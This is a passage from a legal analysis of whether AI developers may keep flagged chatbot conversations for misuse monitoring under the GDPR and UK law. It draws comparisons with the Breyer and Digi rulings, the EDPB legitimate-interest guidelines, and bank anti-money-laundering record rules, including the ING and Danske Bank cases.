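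The court held that purpose limitation allowed the copying if the new use was compatible with the original one. It saw a link between fixing errors in a customer database and providing the service those customers had paid for, and thought customers could reasonably expect such work. But it held that storage limitation barred Digi from keeping the copy longer than it needed to run the tests and correct the errors, even if making the copy was lawful.

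Training a misuse detector resembles Digi's testing in some ways. Anthropic kept the flagged chat to detect misuse, and a better detector serves the same aim. If Anthropic removes the user's ID first, the training should have little direct effect on her.

The comparison weakens when the user has refused training, because Digi's customers had not refused the copying. The nurse turned off a setting about training and would reasonably expect her chats to stay out of it, even if the privacy policy makes an exception. Chats are also far more revealing than a telecoms company's customer records. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, their sex lives and crimes they have suffered or committed, and flagged chats are especially likely to cover these subjects. Removing the user's ID helps, but Anthropic can still reconnect it, and details in a conversation can identify its author. The GDPR's extra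 condition for health data would apply here too.

Training a detector on confirmed abuse would probably pass the test, at least if Anthropic removed identifying details and limited access. Training it on false alarms is harder to justify, but a small sample might pass. Training Claude on either kind of chat would probably fail when the user has refused, because the link to misuse detection is weak and the use contradicts her choice.

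The *Digi* ruling on storage raises a separate problem about how long data is kept. A two-year limit on the log achieves little if a copy stays in a training set for longer. Anthropic's training notice gives no fixed period for training data and instead lists factors, including how long the company needs the data to explain a model's behaviour or train future versions. Anthropic can reasonably keep some old cases to check that a new classifier still catches them, but that would justify keeping a selected set, not every chat its software has flagged.

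### How many flagged chats would be harmless

Whether two years is fair also depends on how often the software flags people who have done nothing wrong. Because abuse is so rare, most of the chats flagged by even an accurate classifier can be harmless. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose a company handles 300 million chats in a month, and one in 100,000 is abusive. Its classifier flags 90% of the abusive chats and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then read every flagged chat and correctly judge 95% of the abusive ones and 95% of the harmless ones.

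| Stage | Abusive chats | Harmless chats |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | 3,000 | 299,997,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 2,700 | About 300,000 |
| Still suspected after human review | About 2,565 | About 15,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged chats are abusive. If the company keeps all flagged chats for two years without reviewing them, and its traffic stays the same, it will eventually hold about 7.3 million, only about 65,000 of them abusive.

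Human review removes most of the mistakes. The company can delete about 285,000 harmless chats as soon as reviewers clear them, which raises the abusive share of the remaining chats to about 15%. Most people whose chats the company still keeps are innocent, so even a reviewer's decision should be open to challenge.

At two minutes a chat, reviewers would need about 10,000 hours a month to read all 302,700. Strangers would also be reading 300,000 harmless conversations, some of them deeply private. The nurse may be better off if a reviewer reads the chat for a few minutes than if it stays in a log for two years, but someone who had described an assault might prefer that software kept the text and nobody read it.

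Review protects users only if the company then stores cleared users' chats for less time. Google's notice applies its three-year period to reviewed chats and makes no exception for those in which the reviewer found no problem.

The company could also improve the classifier. To make half of the flagged chats abusive without missing any more abuse, it would have to cut wrong flags from one innocent chat in 1,000 to about one in 110,000. The share of correct flags depends just as heavily on how common abuse is. If one chat in 1,000 were abusive, about 47% of flags would be correct even with the original classifier. A company can reach that rate of abuse by defining it broadly enough to include spam and other minor violations, but then it is harder to cite weapons or terrorism as the reason for storing chats for two years.

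Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not state in their retention terms what share of consumer chats their systems flag or how many of those flags are wrong. Those figures would settle much of this argument. Forrester's figure for Fable 5's safeguards is no substitute, because it counts redirected requests, not chats kept for longer. A company that wants to keep flagged chats for two years should be able to publish the share that its reviewers confirm as abusive, since this would reveal little to criminals.

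### What regulators have decided

The best-known European decision against a chatbot company concerned training. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. The Garante found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground, had not informed people properly and had failed to report a data breach from March 2023. It also criticised the lack of age checks. OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

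The case did not decide how long a company may keep a flagged chat, or whether a user who opts out of training can keep her chats out of a safety classifier. OpenAI set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, so the Garante passed the file to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which became the lead regulator for any continuing violations. Anthropic and Google also provide their consumer chatbots in the European Economic Area through Irish companies, so a ruling on keeping chats for safety purposes would most likely come from the Irish commission.

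A user can start that process by objecting to the company. Under the July 2026 policy that ConductAtlas recorded, Anthropic promises to answer European requests within one month, though it can take two more months for complex ones. If it refuses to stop using the nurse's chat, she can complain to a regulator. But unless the company tells her about the flag, she may not know she has anything to object to, and by the time she finds out, the company may already have trained a classifier on her chat.

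## Website security logs kept over a user's objection

In the leading European case on security logs kept against a person's wishes, Patrick Breyer, a German privacy activist and Pirate Party politician, sued the German state to stop its websites from storing his IP address after each visit. The state said it needed the records to deal with attacks. The EU Court of Justice ruled on the case in 2016. AI developers face much the same legal test when they keep a European user's chats for safety without her consent.

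### What the websites stored

Most of the federal websites that Breyer visited logged every visit. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), each entry recorded the page requested, any words typed into a search field, the time, the amount of data transferred and whether the request succeeded. It also recorded the visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. The government kept the logs to prevent attacks and prosecute attackers. It was particularly concerned about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with requests until it stops working.

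Breyer had no account or privacy setting he could use to opt out, so he asked the courts to bar storage of his IP address after each visit. He accepted one exception for storage needed to restore a site after a fault. A local court dismissed his claim in 2008.

In 2013 a regional court in Berlin ruled partly in favor of Patrick Breyer. It barred the German government from keeping his IP address with the time of his visit to a government website if he had revealed his identity while using the site, for example by entering an email address that contained his name. If he had not, the court reasoned, only his internet provider could connect the address to him, so the government did not hold personal data. Both sides appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which referred two questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

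### When an IP address is personal data

The first question was whether data protection law applied to the logs. Breyer's provider gave him a dynamic IP address, which changed with each new connection, and the government could not identify him from the address alone.

The EU court held that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. German law appeared to offer such means, because an operator could report an attack to the authorities, who could get the attacker's name from the provider and prosecute. The address would not be personal data for the operator if identifying the visitor were illegal or took so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification was insignificant.

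The German government kept the logs so that it could trace attackers. That same ability made ordinary visitors identifiable, which helped bring the logs under data protection law. An AI developer has a weaker case than the government had for treating its logs as anonymous, because it usually holds the account details itself.

### Why German law could not rule out the security interest

The second question concerned a German statute that let online services use personal data only as far as necessary to provide the service during a particular visit and charge for it. Most German legal scholars thought this required operators to delete the data when the visit ended, unless they needed it for billing. On that reading, Breyer would have won however much the government needed its logs.

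The EU court rejected that reading as incompatible with the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. The directive allowed processing for legitimate interests. Member states had to leave room to weigh the interests in each case, so they could not decide the outcome in advance for a whole category of data. The government might have a legitimate interest in keeping its websites working after an individual visit ended.

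The ruling was only a narrow win for the government. The court required the German courts to weigh the government's interest against Breyer's, which they had not yet done, and did not itself approve the logs.

On 16 May 2017 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, 2017) set aside the regional court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that the state could store IP addresses after a visit if this was necessary to keep its services working and visitors' rights did not outweigh that interest. The regional court had not established whether storage was necessary. The state itself said that many of its portals stored no IP addresses because they faced no "Angriffsdruck" (pressure of attack). The regional court now had to assess the danger to the other websites before weighing it against Breyer's rights, and it had to take due account of deterrence and prosecution.

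In his press release on the ruling, *Top German Court on Internet tracking*, Breyer presented the case as a dispute over whether citizens have a right to use the internet anonymously. The courts did not give users an absolute right to anonymity or operators an absolute right to log visits. Neither court set a maximum storage period.

The state's admission about its other portals matters for AI developers too. An organisation that runs one service without a log should be able to explain why it needs a log on another.

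### The three steps, applied to a prompt log

The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept legitimate interests as a legal ground, in Article 6(1)(f). The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) draft *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) set three conditions for relying on this ground, all of which must be met. The organisation must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's interests and rights must not override it.

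**A real and lawful interest.** The law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft Guidelines on legitimate interest* (2024) summarises the first step as requiring an interest that is lawful, precisely articulated and present. A developer that wants to detect people using its model to write malware can meet this requirement. Anthropic's later retention article gives the purpose as "To support our safety work", which is too vague to show what the log must achieve.

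Recital 47 of the GDPR recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary. Recital 49 does the same for network and information security, meaning a system's ability to resist accidents and attacks. Its examples include stopping denial-of-service attacks and preventing unauthorised access.

Recital 49 clearly fits cases where someone uses stolen access keys to flood a developer's API or tries to make a chatbot reveal other customers' data. It fits less well when someone asks a chatbot to write a phishing email, because the developer's systems are secure and working normally and the victim is a third party. Recital 47 has a similar limit, because it most naturally applies to a business checking for fraud against itself.

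Article 6(1)(f) also covers the interests of third parties, so the developer can rely on the potential victim's interest in not being defrauded. The developer has its own interest in preventing criminal use of its product. It should connect the log to that product, however, because the Court of Justice held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that a general wish to help the police is a weak ground for a private company.

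The second step is to test for strict necessity. The developer must ask whether a less intrusive method would work about as well, such as keeping classifier scores without the text, keeping only flagged chats, or deleting everything sooner. It does not have to choose a method that would miss the misuse it is trying to detect.

Developers' own practices can weaken their case for keeping logs, as the German government's did. OpenAI lets approved business customers do without ordinary monitoring logs, and AWS keeps only flagged content for most of the OpenAI models it offers. A developer can reply that the danger differs between customers and models. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models follows this reasoning, which is close to the German court's idea of attack pressure. But the court wanted findings about the danger to each service, and a model's general capability is only indirect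 evidence of that danger. Figures for confirmed misuse of each model, with and without stored text, would be much better evidence.

The third step is to balance the benefit against the effect on the person. The organisation has to consider what the data reveals, what could happen to the person, what she could reasonably expect, and any safeguards.

Chats usually weigh more heavily in the balance than IP addresses. An address and a page name might show that someone read about bankruptcy on a government website, whereas a chat might contain her debts, her employer's name and her reasons for hiding the problem from her husband. Privacy World's *Balancing the scales* (2024), a legal commentary on the guidelines, reports the board's warning that some security measures involve extensive and potentially intrusive analysis of metadata and the content of communications, which affects the balance.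 A misuse classifier is designed to analyse content, and it analyses most users' chats without any prior suspicion.

A company cannot settle what users expect by mentioning the log in its privacy policy. Under the board's draft, the required privacy information is not enough by itself to create a reasonable expectation. A clear notice on the screen where someone opens a temporary chat should count for more. If the notice says the company will keep a copy for 30 days for safety, she can decide what to type. She would have less reason to expect the company to keep the chat for two years if it is flagged.

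The draft also gives no extra credit for safeguards that the GDPR already requires. Encryption may be part of a developer's ordinary security duty, so it adds little to the developer's case. Deleting a chat as soon as a reviewer clears it, or letting an outside auditor inspect every access, could help more.

A short-lived log of all traffic to a highly capable model could pass the test if software does nearly all the reading and the developer can show that it detects serious misuse. Keeping every flagged chat for two years without review probably fails the test for most of those chats, because even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless chats than abusive ones. Once a reviewer has cleared a chat, the developer needs a new reason to keep it.

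### The dispute over the guidelines

The EDPB adopted the guidelines as a draft on 8 October 2024 and took comments until 20 November. In April 2026 it still listed only the draft, version 1.0, and it does not appear to have adopted a final version since. The draft is good evidence of how national regulators would approach a complaint, but it does not bind courts.

Businesses can object that the draft makes a flexible legal ground too demanding. Before it starts, a company must justify its choice of method and document how it weighed its interests against those of users, and many safeguards do not count in its favor. Security teams may not know what an attacker will do next, so it can be difficult for them to prove in advance that each piece of data is necessary. The objection would be fair if the rule demanded certainty, but a company can still explain which attacks it expects and change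 what it logs when the evidence changes.

Some commercial advisers were hostile, but Privacy World expected many organisations to be relieved if their uses resembled the board's examples. Later, in June 2026, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* criticised EU governments for moving proposed GDPR reforms out of binding law and into recitals and board guidance, while expanding the board's mandate.

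Privacy groups, by contrast, worry that companies will treat their own commercial interests as sufficient grounds to override an objection. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems, the Austrian group's founder, called a plan to write legitimate interests for AI into the GDPR a "digital expropriation of Europeans". He objected mainly to the use of personal data for profit. A log that protects people from fraud is easier to justify, provided the developer doesn't also use it to improve its products.

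### What happens when a user objects

A developer that passes the three-step test can start keeping a log, but a user can still object under Article 21. The developer must then show "compelling legitimate grounds" to continue, unless it needs her data for legal claims. It must also tell her about her right to object, clearly and separately from other information.

The burden of proof has changed since Breyer sued. Under the 1995 directive, it was the person objecting who had to have compelling grounds.

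"Compelling" grounds must go beyond the interest that justified the log, or the right to object would add nothing. The EDPB expects the grounds to be essential to the organisation or to the third party it is protecting. An example is preventing serious and immediate harm to the organisation's systems. Convenience or the general usefulness of a larger dataset would not be enough.

A developer has a good argument against letting everyone opt out of the security log. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are abusive. If 1% of the honest users and half of the abusive ones opt out, the log loses about 100,000 people, including 500 abusers. It would then omit only 1% of all users but half of the abusers. Someone who opts out would be about 100 times as likely to be abusive as someone who stays, although 199 out of 200 people who opt out would be innocent.

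This supports continuing to monitor future chats more than it supports keeping a particular old one. If the nurse from the earlier examples objects to the storage of her flagged question about a sedative, the developer can have someone read it. If the reviewer decides it was an ordinary professional question, the developer no longer has a compelling reason to keep it, and the nurse can demand that it be erased. The developer has the strongest possible grounds for keeping it if the reviewer finds a credible plan to poison someone.

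While the developer considers her objection, she can ask it to restrict the data under Article 18. The developer may then store the chat but generally may not use it, except for purposes such as legal claims or protecting another person's rights. That should at least keep the chat out of a training set until the dispute is over.

### Health data and suspected crimes

Two further GDPR rules make chats harder to keep than IP addresses. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and certain other sensitive matters unless one of its own exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. So a developer could pass all three steps above and still have no right to keep a message about someone's depression.

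The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has manifestly made public, legal claims, and substantial public interest with a basis in law. Someone who has refused storage has not consented to it, a private chat has not been made public, and most logged chats will never be part of a legal claim. That leaves substantial public interest, for which the developer needs a law that authorises its monitoring. The EU has no general law of that kind for chatbot misuse.

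Under the Court of Justice's case law, the prohibition doesn't depend on whether the company meant to collect sensitive data, so the company could argue only weakly that it is searching for malware and has no interest in anyone's health. The prohibition can also cover information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, and a single sensitive item can bring a dataset collected as a whole within it.

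Breyer's case could have raised the same problem, since the government's logs included search terms. A visitor who searched a health ministry's website for HIV treatment might have revealed her own illness. But Breyer's claim was about his IP address, so the court did not need to decide whether the government could keep the search terms.

Applied strictly, Article 9 would make almost any log of free text unlawful without explicit consent or a specific law. Regulators may hesitate to go that far. A developer can reduce the problem by removing the health details its software can find before storing the text, and by keeping unflagged text only briefly. Neither method makes it lawful to keep the sensitive data that remains.

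Article 10 of the GDPR covers personal data about criminal convictions and offences. A private company may process such data only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises the processing with suitable safeguards. The article does not mention suspicions, so how strong a suspicion must be before the rule applies is unclear. UK law partly resolves this by expressly including alleged offences.

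A raw classifier score of 0.7 for "possible fraud" is probably too uncertain to count as offence data in many EU countries. A reviewer's note that an identified user tried to defraud pensioners comes much closer. The developer cannot safely avoid the rule by recording a "policy violation" if the accompanying text describes a crime. As its review process improves, its records look more like a private file on offenders, and it has a greater need for a law that permits them.

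### Britain's shortcut for crime prevention

Britain has dropped the balancing step for some purposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a separate legal ground called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers detecting, investigating and preventing crime, as well as national security, emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. A private organisation that relies on it must still show the processing is necessary, but doesn't have to weigh the benefit against the person's rights.

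The *Breyer* judgment stopped EU member states from prescribing the outcome of the balancing test for a whole category of data, but Britain can now write its own list of interests for which Parliament has in effect done the weighing in advance. Ordinary network security is not on that list. The act names it as an example of a legitimate interest, so an organisation that relies on it still has to carry out the balancing test.

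A developer could use the shortcut for a log kept to detect fraud or child abuse, but not for one kept to enforce usage rules against legal content, such as spam or explicit fiction. A log kept for both purposes would need both legal grounds. British users can still object, and the developer must then show compelling grounds, which means doing the weighing for that person that the act let it skip at the start.

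The rules on sensitive and criminal data still apply under the new ground. But Britain has a separate condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, which can apply where asking for consent would defeat that purpose and there is a substantial public interest. A developer might be able to use this condition to keep a health-related chat that also contains evidence of a crime. It would not justify keeping everyone's health-related chats in case one of them contains such evidence.

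### The EU's plan for AI and legitimate interests

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, stating that organisations may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Many developers already do this, but its legality is disputed.

In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that EU governments, which negotiate through the Council, had explicitly opposed the article in their latest draft. Agence Europe (2026) also noted that the EU's data protection authorities had been more favourable, on condition that the law included safeguards. But by September Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, had proposed restoring the article, and on 21 October the Council adopted a version now numbered Article 88bis.

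Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany's reported objections concerned cookie rules, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, which may explain why noyb still counted Germany as a supporter of the AI article.

The change is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Ströbele Romero (2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in October. Opposition extends beyond privacy groups. In *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, Kitson (2026) reported that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal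 data for AI without consent.

Critics and commentators disagree about how much the Council's text would change. According to noyb, it would create an automatic presumption that an AI company's interest prevails. In the German analysis *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) concludes that the balancing test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), on which the new article relies. This reading fits the structure of the text better, though regulators might still treat the article as a signal to be more lenient.

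Misuse monitoring could count as part of operating an AI system, so the article would probably help a developer with the first of the three steps. It would not show that 30 days of storage is necessary.

The right to object may matter more. The Commission's version called for an unconditional right to object, with no exception for compelling grounds. If that had applied to misuse monitoring, a fraudster could have opted out of the log by asking. The Council's version refers to the ordinary right in Article 21, which lets a developer refuse if its grounds are strong enough. In noyb's view, this adds no protection because Article 21 already applies, but it removes a serious problem that the original proposal posed for safety teams.

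The Council also included a narrow exception for sensitive data. Cornelißen explains that it covers only data that is in training material incidentally, and that a company that finds such data must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. The exception could help a developer whose training set contains a few stray medical details, but it offers little support for deliberately keeping a flagged chat about a patient's overdose so that staff can read it.

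## Bank records under anti-money-laundering law

Website operators and AI developers mostly justify their security logs by legitimate interests, which leaves users a right to object. Banks can often rely on a legal obligation, which is a stronger basis. To combat money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income, EU law requires banks to identify their customers, monitor their transactions and keep the records for years.

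### Why a customer cannot opt out

The GDPR ground for these records is legal obligation. Danske Bank, for instance, cites this ground for identity and anti-money-laundering checks in its privacy notice for Finnish customers, and names the Finnish act that imposes them. Customers therefore have no consent to withdraw, and the bank must keep the records the law requires even if they object or request erasure.

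A customer who refuses the checks cannot open an account, because a bank must turn away anyone whose checks it cannot complete. The bank must still document the refusal and keep the record for five years, whether it turned her away or she changed her mind.

Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, a legal obligation that justifies processing personal data must come from the law of the EU or a member state, and that law must serve a public interest and be proportionate to it. A company therefore cannot create such an obligation by writing a retention rule into its terms of service. The obligation justifies only the processing needed to comply with it, so a bank that collects more than the law requires needs another legal basis for the extra data.

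### What banks must keep

Until 10 July 2027, banks in the European Union follow national laws based on Directive 2015/849. From that date, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will apply to them directly. According to its recitals, member states had applied the older rules inconsistently.

Article 77 of the new regulation, set out in Springlex's *Article 77 Record retention* (2024), requires banks to keep:

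- copies of the documents and information they obtained when checking the customer;
- a record of each assessment of possibly suspicious activity, with the information considered and the result, even if the bank decided there was nothing to report;
- the evidence needed to identify individual transactions;
- information obtained through partnerships in which banks share data about laundering, and a record of each exchange.

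Banks may not redact these records, so a bank cannot black out a customer's photograph at her request. A bank may keep a reference to a document instead of a copy if it can produce the information immediately and nobody can alter it.

Banks must keep the records for five years from the end of the customer relationship, the date of a one-off transaction, or the date of a refusal. They must then delete the personal data unless another law justifies keeping it. An authority such as a financial supervisor or prosecutor can require up to five more years of retention, case by case, if that is necessary to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute money laundering or terrorist financing. A transitional rule lets banks keep documents relating to laundering cases pending on 10 July 2027 for five years from that date, and member states may add five more if they establish the need.

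The current directive also sets a retention period of five years, extendable by up to five more, but it lets member states allow or require the extension through general legislation. Luxembourg, for example, lets a bank decide to extend retention if its internal anti-laundering measures need it, a choice that Article 77 does not give banks.

Banks' duty to record their assessments of alerts they dismissed is the hardest rule to reconcile with the argument that an AI developer should delete a chat once a reviewer clears it. Banks earn money from their customers and may be tempted to explain away suspicious activity, so a supervisor needs to see why a bank dismissed an alert. An AI developer may face the same temptation with a large business customer. But nobody outside the company has a general duty to inspect its cleared flags, so the main reason for keeping them does not apply.

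### What banks may do with the records

According to Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), banks may process personal data under the regulation only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. They may not use it for any incompatible purpose or any commercial purpose. For example, if a customer explains during an anti-laundering check that a large deposit came from her late mother's estate, the bank may not share that information with its investment sales team.

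The bank also holds records of her payments for other purposes, such as running the account, and those uses fall under the GDPR's ordinary rules rather than the ban. The bank therefore has to know why it holds each record, even when two records contain the same fact.

Article 76 also lets banks process sensitive data where strictly necessary to prevent money laundering, while AI developers have no law that permits them to process such data. To do so, banks must tell customers about the processing, use accurate data from reliable sources, secure it well, and not let it lead to biased or discriminatory decisions. Payment records contain a lot of sensitive data. The CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority, points out that a donation can reveal a customer's politics or religion, and a psychiatrist's bill can reveal their state of health.

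Banks that handle data about crime need procedures that distinguish between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. A misuse-monitoring log is unlikely to meet that standard if it records a classifier's flag and a reviewer's finding under the same "policy violation" label.

Banks may use automated systems, including AI, to decide whether to accept or keep a customer, but a human must be meaningfully involved. The customer can ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it. These rights don't extend to reports of suspicious activity, because a launderer who learned of a report could move the money.

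### One customer's records in Luxembourg

A bank deletes different parts of a customer's file at different times, because different laws cover them. Suppose a woman opens an account in Luxembourg in January 2018 and closes it on 30 June 2026. The bank copies her identity card on the first day, and its systems never find any sign of fraud. The table applies the CNPD's guidance to five of her records.

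| Record | When the period ends | Deletion date |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of her identity card | Five years after the account closes | 30 June 2031 |
| Payment made in March 2018 | Five years after the account closes, which is later than the accounting deadline | 30 June 2031 |
| Payment made in May 2026 | Ten years after the end of the financial year, under accounting law | 1 January 2037 |
| Recorded telephone order for shares, May 2026 | Five years after the recording, or up to seven if the financial supervisor asks | May 2031, or May 2033 at the latest |
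| Data used to calculate her fraud risk | When the customer relationship ends | 30 June 2026 |

The five-year period starts only when she leaves the bank, so the bank will have held the copy of her identity card for more than 13 years when it deletes it. Accounting law would have allowed the bank to keep the record of the 2018 payment only until the end of 2028, but anti-laundering law extends that to 2031. The bank can keep the record of the 2026 payment longer under accounting law, but not for anti-laundering purposes after June 2031.

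The bank may also keep contract records, such as account statements, for up to ten years as evidence in case of a dispute. This allowance does not cover information it collected only for anti-laundering checks, such as a watchlist search. The CNPD states that once a law requires erasure, a company cannot keep data it collected under that law by claiming a legitimate interest instead.

For now, national law lets a Luxembourg bank keep records for the five extra years if it documents why it needs them. The regulator warns that ten years should not become the default for every customer. This customer's basic period runs until 2031. The new regulation will apply by then, so the bank could keep the records longer only if an authority required it.

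If a retention period starts only when an account closes, it never starts for an account that stays open. The CNPD found that this can happen when a bank blocks an account until the customer proves her identity and she never responds. It recommends that banks remind the customer and then close the account within a year of blocking it. An AI developer that suspends an account indefinitely would have the same problem if its retention period began only at closure.

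### ING's scans of identity cards

Poland's data protection authority fined ING Bank Śląski, which is mostly owned by the Dutch ING Group, for acting as if the law required it to copy identity documents when the law only allowed it to. The bank had not copied customers' identity documents before Poland amended its anti-money-laundering law in July 2018, but it then rewrote its procedures. Between 1 April 2019 and 23 September 2020, it scanned the documents of customers and potential customers in every situation the new procedures listed, and often refused to serve people until it had a scan.

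Some of these situations had nothing to do with money laundering. Notes from Poland described a bank that would not accept a person's complaint about a cash machine without scanning an identity card.

The authority, UODO, explained its reasoning in *The bank cannot scan customers' identity cards without appropriate purpose analysis* (2025). Polish law allows a bank to copy a document if its anti-money-laundering checks require it. The bank must assess the risk that a particular customer or activity poses and choose measures to match. ING had skipped that assessment, so it could not show which scans the law justified.

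Poland's data protection authority decided on 23 July 2025 that ING had breached the GDPR's rules on lawful processing, purpose limitation and collecting no more data than necessary. It fined the bank 18,416,400 zloty (€4,375,273) (EDPB, *Polish SA*, 2025).

UODO did not find that any customer had suffered harm. It stressed the scale of the case (ING had 4.72 million customers in 2020) and the risk of identity theft. A Polish identity card shows a national identification number, a photograph and the parents' names, which a criminal could use to take out a loan in someone else's name.

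ING replied that it had collected the scans solely to comply with anti-laundering law. It had since limited copying to new customers and changes in existing customers' details. The defence has some merit, because a bank that checks too little also risks a penalty, and scanning everyone is the safest way to avoid one. But that risk could explain only the scans that had some connection with laundering. The fine was small for the bank, at about 0.4% of its 2024 net profit of 4.4 billion zloty.

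ING challenged the decision in Warsaw's administrative court, but the court upheld the full fine (Telepolis, *ING skanował dowody. Sąd podtrzymał karę*, early November 2026). Chałas (2026), in *Kiedy bank może skopiować dowód osobisty?*, treats the case as a guide to the limits of anti-laundering procedures. Polish law allows a further appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court.

According to Rzeczpospolita's *Bank prosi o skan dowodu* (2026), the head of Poland's financial intelligence unit confirmed in August 2026 that banks may lawfully ask customers to email a scan of an identity document, but added that the law does not require this method. The new EU regulation will strengthen a bank's case for keeping a copy of a document it obtained during a customer check, but not one it obtained while handling a complaint about a cash machine.

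Polish courts have been strict about data that no law requires banks to keep. On 10 July 2025 the Supreme Administrative Court sided with UODO in another dispute with ING, over data from credit inquiries that did not lead to a contract. According to UODO's newsletter, the court also held that a former customer's possible future claims do not justify keeping her data. Luxembourg's regulator is more permissive about keeping data for possible future claims.

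These decisions matter to AI developers because "where the law requires it" is a standard exception in their retention terms, even under zero data retention (ZDR). After the ING decision, a developer that relies on this exception in Europe should be able to name the law and explain why it covers the particular chat.

### Danske Bank's missing deletion rules

Denmark's case concerned the end of the retention period. In 2020 Danske Bank told the Danish data protection authority that it had found a problem with deleting personal data it might no longer have a business reason to use. The authority opened a case that November. According to the EDPB's *Danish SA* (2022), the authority found that, for more than 400 systems, the bank could not document that it had set rules for storing and deleting data, or that anyone had deleted data manually. The systems processed the personal data of millions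 of people.

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes an organisation responsible for demonstrating that it follows the rules, so the authority did not have to prove that Danske Bank had kept any particular customer's file too long. The authority concluded that the bank could not demonstrate compliance. In April 2022 it reported the bank to the police and proposed a fine of 10 million kroner, about €1.3 million.

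That was only a proposal, because Danish courts set such fines and can set them much lower than the regulator wants. The law firm Njord Law described an earlier case against the furniture company IDdesign, in which the authority sought 1.5 million kroner and the court imposed 100,000. The court found that the company had merely been negligent and had forgotten data in an old system. It also based the fine on IDdesign's own turnover rather than that of the larger group that owned it. Prosecutors appealed.

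Danske Bank had raised the problem itself. It said that making all its systems compliant had been more complex than it expected, according to Finextra's *Danish data protection watchdog launches criminal case against Danske Bank*. That is believable for an old bank with hundreds of systems, but the GDPR makes no exception for complexity.

An AI developer could easily end up in the same position, because one flagged chat may exist in the main log, a reviewer's queue, a backup and a classifier's training set. The developer would have to show that each has a deletion rule that works.

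### Whether the records reduce laundering

Old bank records are useful because investigators often discover laundering late. If they arrest a drug dealer in 2026, they may need to trace payments from 2022 that looked ordinary to the bank at the time. Without the records, they could not show where the money went.

The anti-laundering system as a whole still produces poor results. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that authorities confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits in the EU. A year later, it reported that authorities investigated only about 10% of banks' suspicious transaction reports further. The policy researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that anti-laundering policy affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances worldwide and cost businesses over 100 times what governments recovered.

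These figures don't isolate the effect of retention. They miss criminals whom the checks deter, and much of the failure happens after banks report their suspicions, when police lack the time to follow them up. A better test would be the age of the records investigators needed in successful prosecutions. If nearly all were less than two years old, it would be hard to defend keeping every customer's records for five years after they leave the bank. Anthropic's 30-day rule also lacks this kind of evidence.

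The five-year period seems to come more from convention than from measurement. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-laundering standards, has recommended at least five years since 1990, and the EU adopted the same minimum in 1991. The period has stayed the same even though payments have changed a great deal since then.

Critics also object that banks keep these records on everyone, although very few customers launder money. In November 2022 the EU Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public. The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify even serious interferences with privacy, but held that public access was not strictly necessary for that purpose.

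The best defence of requiring banks to retain records is that it adds fairly little to what they store anyway. Banks need transaction records to run accounts, prepare their own books and settle disputes. Anti-laundering law mainly requires them to add copies of identity documents and records of suspicion, and to keep records of some older payments for longer. Requiring a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) to accept a misuse-monitoring log adds much more, because the developer would otherwise store almost no text.

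### How far the comparison applies to AI logs

Misuse-monitoring logs resemble bank records in that both cover many innocent people to find a few offenders, and both may reveal a pattern that no single prompt or transaction would. But banks keep their records within a system of several institutions that AI developers mostly lack.

A legislature decided that banks must keep records and for how long, whereas Anthropic chose its own retention periods of 30 days, or two years for flagged text. Banks also look for offences defined by law, while an AI developer's usage policies prohibit a wide range of conduct, some of it legal, and the developer can rewrite them.

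Supervisors can inspect a bank's procedures and punish it for keeping too little data, and data protection authorities can punish it for keeping too much. Banks report their suspicions to a financial intelligence unit, a public body that analyses the reports and decides whether to pass them to investigators. An AI developer that suspects fraud usually has to judge the matter alone. The closest equivalent for AI developers in the United States is the duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

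Supervision protects customers, and it also helps make anti-laundering checks effective. The EU has required dealers in goods to carry out these checks when a buyer pays more than €10,000 in cash. The recitals to its new regulation call this approach ineffective, citing dealers' poor understanding of the rules, a lack of supervision and the small number of reports. From July 2027, the EU will exempt most of these dealers and limit large cash payments instead. A duty to keep AI logs could fail in the same way if nobody checked the logs or acted on them.

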